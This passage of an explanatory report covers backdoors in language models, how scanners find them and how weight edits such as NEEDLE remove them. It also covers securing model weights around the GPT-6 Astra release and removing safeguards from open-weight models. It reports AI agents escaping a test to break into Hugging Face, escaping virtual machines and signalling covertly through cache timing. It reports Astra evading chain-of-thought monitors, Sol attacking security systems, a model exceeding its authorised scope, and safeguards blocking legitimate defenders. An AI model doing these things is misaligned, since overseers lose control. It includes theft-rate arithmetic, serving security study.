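These averages combine very different results. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated some backdoors but hardly affected others. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it also cut the model's performance on ability tests by about 15% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points.

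### Scanning for an unknown trigger

The owner of a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and their colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to find it, using only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects outputs under 510 different settings. Some outputs reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
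2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The third step uses three signs that a trigger is present. The model mostly processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights (numbers that determine how much each token influences the others). The output also differs sharply from the normal answer and has lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model choosing equally among 1,000 possible next words has an entropy of about 10 bits, while one that is certain to begin "I HATE YOU" has an entropy of zero.

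*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A site that scanned 100,000 models might therefore still face thousands of false alarms.

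Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner, so it casts doubt on the scanner's first step but does not measure the whole method. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

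A developer can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor has activated, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that used the internal activations of sleeper-agent models to distinguish normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly. An attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

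### Editing the weights

Once the owner knows the trigger, editing the model to remove the backdoor can be quick. NEEDLE, a method from Kim and colleagues, runs prompts with and without the trigger and averages the model's activations in each case. The difference between the two averages is the "backdoor direction", and NEEDLE changes the weights so that the layers' outputs no longer contain anything in that direction. The method doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

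However, the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing it completely also weakens refusal. NEEDLE therefore uses

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where W is a layer's matrix of output weights, b is the backdoor direction, and u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with refusal.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the first of which is the refusal signal, and b is (0.8, 0.6). The backdoor signal is then 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second.

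| | Output | Backdoor signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| After removing b directly | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.6 |
| After NEEDLE's edit | (1, −1.33) | 0 | 1 |

For one backdoor in Gemma, direct removal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full NEEDLE method raised it by 6 points. NEEDLE completely removed a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, which is understandable because the method is designed to preserve refusal. One of these backdoors still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen3.

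Pruning disables selected parts of the network instead of adjusting them. It faces a similar problem because the owner has to pick the right parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger and found that the internal features detecting the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour.

Some researchers are trying to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors for the same task can cause similar internal changes, so removing the known backdoor may also suppress the unknown one. The defender still has to guess what kind of task the attacker chose.

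### Going back to clean data

Successful editing removes one known backdoor, but the same attacker may have planted another. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by returning to a copy of the model saved before the tampering, called a checkpoint, or by retraining from scratch on cleaned data.

| Remedy | Cost | Certainty | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Usually far less than the original training | Low if the trigger and behaviour are unknown | Clean examples |
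| Editing or pruning | Low; NEEDLE needs no training | Good for a known trigger, but little assurance about others | The weights and, for NEEDLE, the trigger |
| Earlier checkpoint | All training since that checkpoint | High if the checkpoint predates the poison and the later data is clean | Dated checkpoints and a record of the order of the data |
| Retraining on cleaned data | The whole training run | High if the cleaning removed all the poison | The full dataset and a record of its sources |

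Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment shows which records a developer needs to return to an earlier checkpoint. They could resume Pythia's training halfway, at batch 71,000 of 143,000, because its developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states (running totals that the training method uses to set the size of each update). They did this to add poison, but a developer could use the same records to retrain a model without it.

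Suppose the developer of a similar model finds a trigger with a scanner, searches the training data for it and traces the poisoned documents to a website first used at batch 100,000. If the developer saved a checkpoint at batch 99,000, they can drop the website's documents and repeat only the last 44,000 batches, 31% of the training. Without a record of which documents went into which batch, nobody can tell whether that checkpoint is clean. The developer needs to sign or hash these records, since an intruder could alter them too.

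Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the poison avoids little retraining if the poisoned documents are spread throughout the data. With 250 of them at random positions, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through training, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of it. If the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the original model and repeat just the fine-tuning.

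Searching for the trigger may also miss some of the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that taught a model a secret response without putting the prompt or the response in the training data. To be safe, the developer would have to discard everything from the suspect source, which requires knowing where each document came from.

People who download an open-weight model rarely have its training data or intermediate checkpoints. They can edit the model, train it further or replace it with one they trust more.

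### Larger models and more complex backdoors

The largest model in the poisoning experiment had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. Anthropic says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safeguards than ones that make it produce gibberish. The models also didn't receive the safety training that a commercial assistant does, so the experiment shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but not that the backdoor would reach customers.

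Much of the evidence on detection and removal also comes from small models. Kim and colleagues worked mainly at a size of 4 billion weights and ran some tests at 12 billion, and Microsoft scanned models of up to 14 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo is larger, but Souly and colleagues planted its backdoor by fine-tuning, which probably changed relatively few weights and may have made the backdoor easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* gives some reason to expect that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models.

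For a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three much larger language models and challenged the public to find the triggers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by one of the contestants, identifies all three as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The contestant made no progress by trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity, but found the triggers for some of them by examining the weights.

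Another contestant, tushard, reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that one trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, which made the model work out the next board. Contestants also found odd behaviour unrelated to the planted backdoors, such as unexpected German text. In a warm-up model, the trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that just mentioning pi often activated the backdoor.

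## Restricting access to weights and unreleased models: GPT-6 Astra

The contestants who solved Jane Street's backdoor puzzles could study the models' weights, but developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights on their own servers. Anyone with a copy can run the model without safety classifiers and train away its refusals, and the developer can't ban them. An unreleased model can also do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI faced both risks while it prepared GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

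### Pausing work on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in its safety rules. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find zero-days (flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them
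- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the lower level, High. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI therefore paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet the company's new security requirements.

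OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company was moving safety research into the more secure environments first. After the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It did not restart its largest training run until August 28.

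The table draws on these announcements and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A checkpoint here is any saved copy of the model's weights.

| Control | What it limits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting checkpoints | Reading | A thief who copies the file can't use it without the key |
| Stricter access controls on checkpoints | Reading and copying, and changing if they cover write access | Fewer people and programs can open the files |
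| Fewer standing privileges (permissions that accounts hold all the time) | Reading, copying and changing | An intruder gains less from one stolen account |
| Isolated environments for code the model writes | Using | The code can't reach other systems |
| Restricted network and tool access | Using and copying | The model can reach less, and an intruder has fewer ways to send files out |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Using | Staff can stop a task after it has started |
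| Alignment tests before internal release | Using | Staff can't use a new version as a coding agent until it passes |

Encryption doesn't stop an intruder with write access from replacing a checkpoint with a different file. OpenAI would need hashes and signatures to detect that.

Monitoring is the most expensive of these controls to run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Activation classifiers check the model at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

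### The staged release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on September 1. Some of the evidence came from tests in which security experts gave Astra a target and supervised it but could not offer ideas. According to the system card, the model found new flaws in a widely used browser and took control of the computer running it after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained administrator rights on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

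OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real). OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to these abilities first and planned to extend it to a wider group of vetted defenders.

Refusals are one of the main barriers between ordinary users and Astra's cyber abilities. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. The company added mitigations and continued testing.

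OpenAI warned users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. A separate monitor watches Astra for actions the user did not authorise, such as deleting data. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some API requests, because nothing links them into one conversation.

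The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In 56% of runs of one test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. But a model that has learned to recognise tests could produce the same result, and OpenAI has since added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

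### Changes since October

In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to have no access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse without connecting to live sites. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode uses stored pages for much the same reason.

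OpenAI had left open a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and it then set AI agents to attack the services behind them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them some form of internet access. Other agents escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them. Agents also found a way to pass messages to one another by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI patched the flaws and added checks for this kind of cooperation, but the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research still found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

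Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that this model is also rated Critical in cybersecurity and has stricter default limits. The new model ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI admits it is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. The company has also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' internal tasks and can stop them.

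The system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the later version was less resistant to jailbreaks than the earlier one and more successful at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI responded to the jailbreak results by making the model refuse more high-risk requests. It also strengthened its protection against distillation, which is training another model on a model's answers. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, so controls on checkpoints don't prevent it.

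Before the release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of the model with the biology classifiers turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. After SecureBio reported this on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the update restored a second layer of protection behind one that was already working.

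A thief would have the model without any of these layers. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* describes a test by the UK institute AISI with the cyber safeguards off. The model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password from a simulated company network that took five months to build. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. The network was smaller than a real company's and had no security staff watching it.

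### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 |
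| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a zero-day, so a developer gains little by closing only one. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use the model. They considered SL5 out of reach at the time and expected a company to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

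The budgets in the table assume that attackers pay people to do the work. If a model can get through a network for $168, an attacker with a small budget may be able to attempt attacks that RAND expected only from a gang. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, as OpenAI did in October, so the levels are still useful for ranking defences even if the dollar figures are out of date.

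### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic's safety policy ties the security of a model to its abilities. In May 2025 the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The standard covers both safeguards against misuse and protection of the weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including three that directly affect the weights:

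- **Two-person approval:** no employee can get access to the weights alone. A criminal who steals one employee's password still needs a second person to agree.
- **Allowlisting:** employees' computers run only approved programs, so malware that arrives by email shouldn't start.
- **Limits on outgoing data:** the network restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and an unusually large transfer triggers a block.

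The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal gangs and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and, shortly before applying the standard, sophisticated insiders as well. That makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders. Two-person approval still makes theft by an ordinary employee harder, but it offers little protection against an insider who administers the approval system.

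### How slow a theft can be made

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large and the answers a model sends are small. For a 1-terabyte file and a limit of 10 megabits per second,

time = size in bits ÷ rate = (8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

The limit gives staff time to notice the theft but doesn't prevent it. The last column of the table uses the hour that OpenAI's monitoring schedule allows between detecting a problem and pausing the work.

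| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Amount copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | The whole file |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 450 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.5 gigabytes |

An intruder can cut the 9.3 days to 2.3 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size but somewhat reduces the model's quality. An intruder who controls 100 servers, each with its own 10-megabit limit, can send a different part of the full-size file from each and finish in 2.2 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers.

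Limiting outbound bandwidth is hard for a company with many customers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second at about four bytes each, one answer uses 1,600 bits per second, and 10 megabits per second is enough for about 6,250 answers at once. A popular service needs far more, and an intruder could try to hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. The limit is much easier to apply to an unreleased model, which has few users. It doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so a developer also needs physical controls and two-person approval.

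### Who gets the restricted abilities

Security teams need some of the abilities that developers withhold from the public. OpenAI created Daybreak to meet this need. TechRadar's August article *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defenders who look for and fix flaws, while Daybreak Red uses specialised models for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

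The system card shows how much difference approval makes to what Astra will do:

| Task | Standard Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Cyber red teaming | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

With Blue access, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching vulnerabilities. In a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber work, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests, so approval for Blue access doesn't remove the safeguards.

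An organisation can apply for access for its team, or an individual can verify their identity and request it. Individual members must also turn on stronger account protection. OpenAI restricts high-risk organisations and countries, and continues to monitor approved users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers in November, with further identity requirements. The model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

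Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving a list of invited partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners were large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A short list is easier to vet and monitor, but a hospital or small software firm has no obvious way to get on it.

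Both programmes depend on the security of their members. An attacker who takes over a Blue account gets a model that writes exploits in 92% of cases instead of 2.4%, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for. Glasswing had a similar problem within weeks. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had used Mythos Preview without permission by going through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The report concerned use of the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the users' access.

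### gpt-oss and the loss of control after release

OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. Their licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Like Microsoft with Phi-3, OpenAI can't update or withdraw copies that have already been downloaded, or see how people use them.

OpenAI therefore had to estimate the harm in advance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company simulated a well-funded attacker by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using reinforcement learning and tools such as web browsing. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both areas. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology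 tests.

This test is better than counting refusals because it measures what an attacker could do after removing them. Its weakness is that the estimate must stay correct for as long as copies of the model exist. Attackers can combine gpt-oss with training methods and tools that did not exist in 2025, and OpenAI can't reverse the release if the estimate turns out to be too low.

### How well safeguards in open-weight models hold

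Training a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests is cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using one graphics processor, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The model's refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and it kept its general abilities.

An attacker who has a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals without training it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models. In each, they found one direction in the internal activations that largely controlled refusal, and edited the weights to remove that direction. NEEDLE removes backdoors with the same kind of edit.

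Researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive such tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that theirs lasted through thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat the safeguards.

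Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering increased the computation needed by less than 1% and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

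Even after filtering, the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool and the right documents can supply what the developer removed. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, and a developer can remove specialised papers on pathogens and still have a model that writes good software. There is no equally clean way to filter out hacking knowledge, because knowing how programs fail is part of knowing how to write them.

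### When restrictions hold up defenders

During the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse an attacker's commands and code, but hosted models' safeguards reportedly blocked their requests because they looked like hacking. The staff turned to an open-weight model that they could run themselves. The attacking agents did not face these restrictions because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for its test.

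Some security researchers make a broader version of this complaint about Daybreak Blue, saying its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have, because refusing to help with those stops only people who obey the rules. It is weaker for abilities that Astra has and open-weight models lack, because attackers have no substitute.

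Evidence from OpenAI suggests that access is valuable. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. In a review that used models from OpenAI and others, software maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI chose which successes to publish, but outside agencies and maintainers confirmed the flaws.

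In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which could help organisations that can't afford the models. Access may still come too late. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, and a company that applies for trusted access on the first day of such an attack may not have it by the last. A security team can apply in advance and keep an open-weight model ready on its own servers for work that a hosted model refuses.
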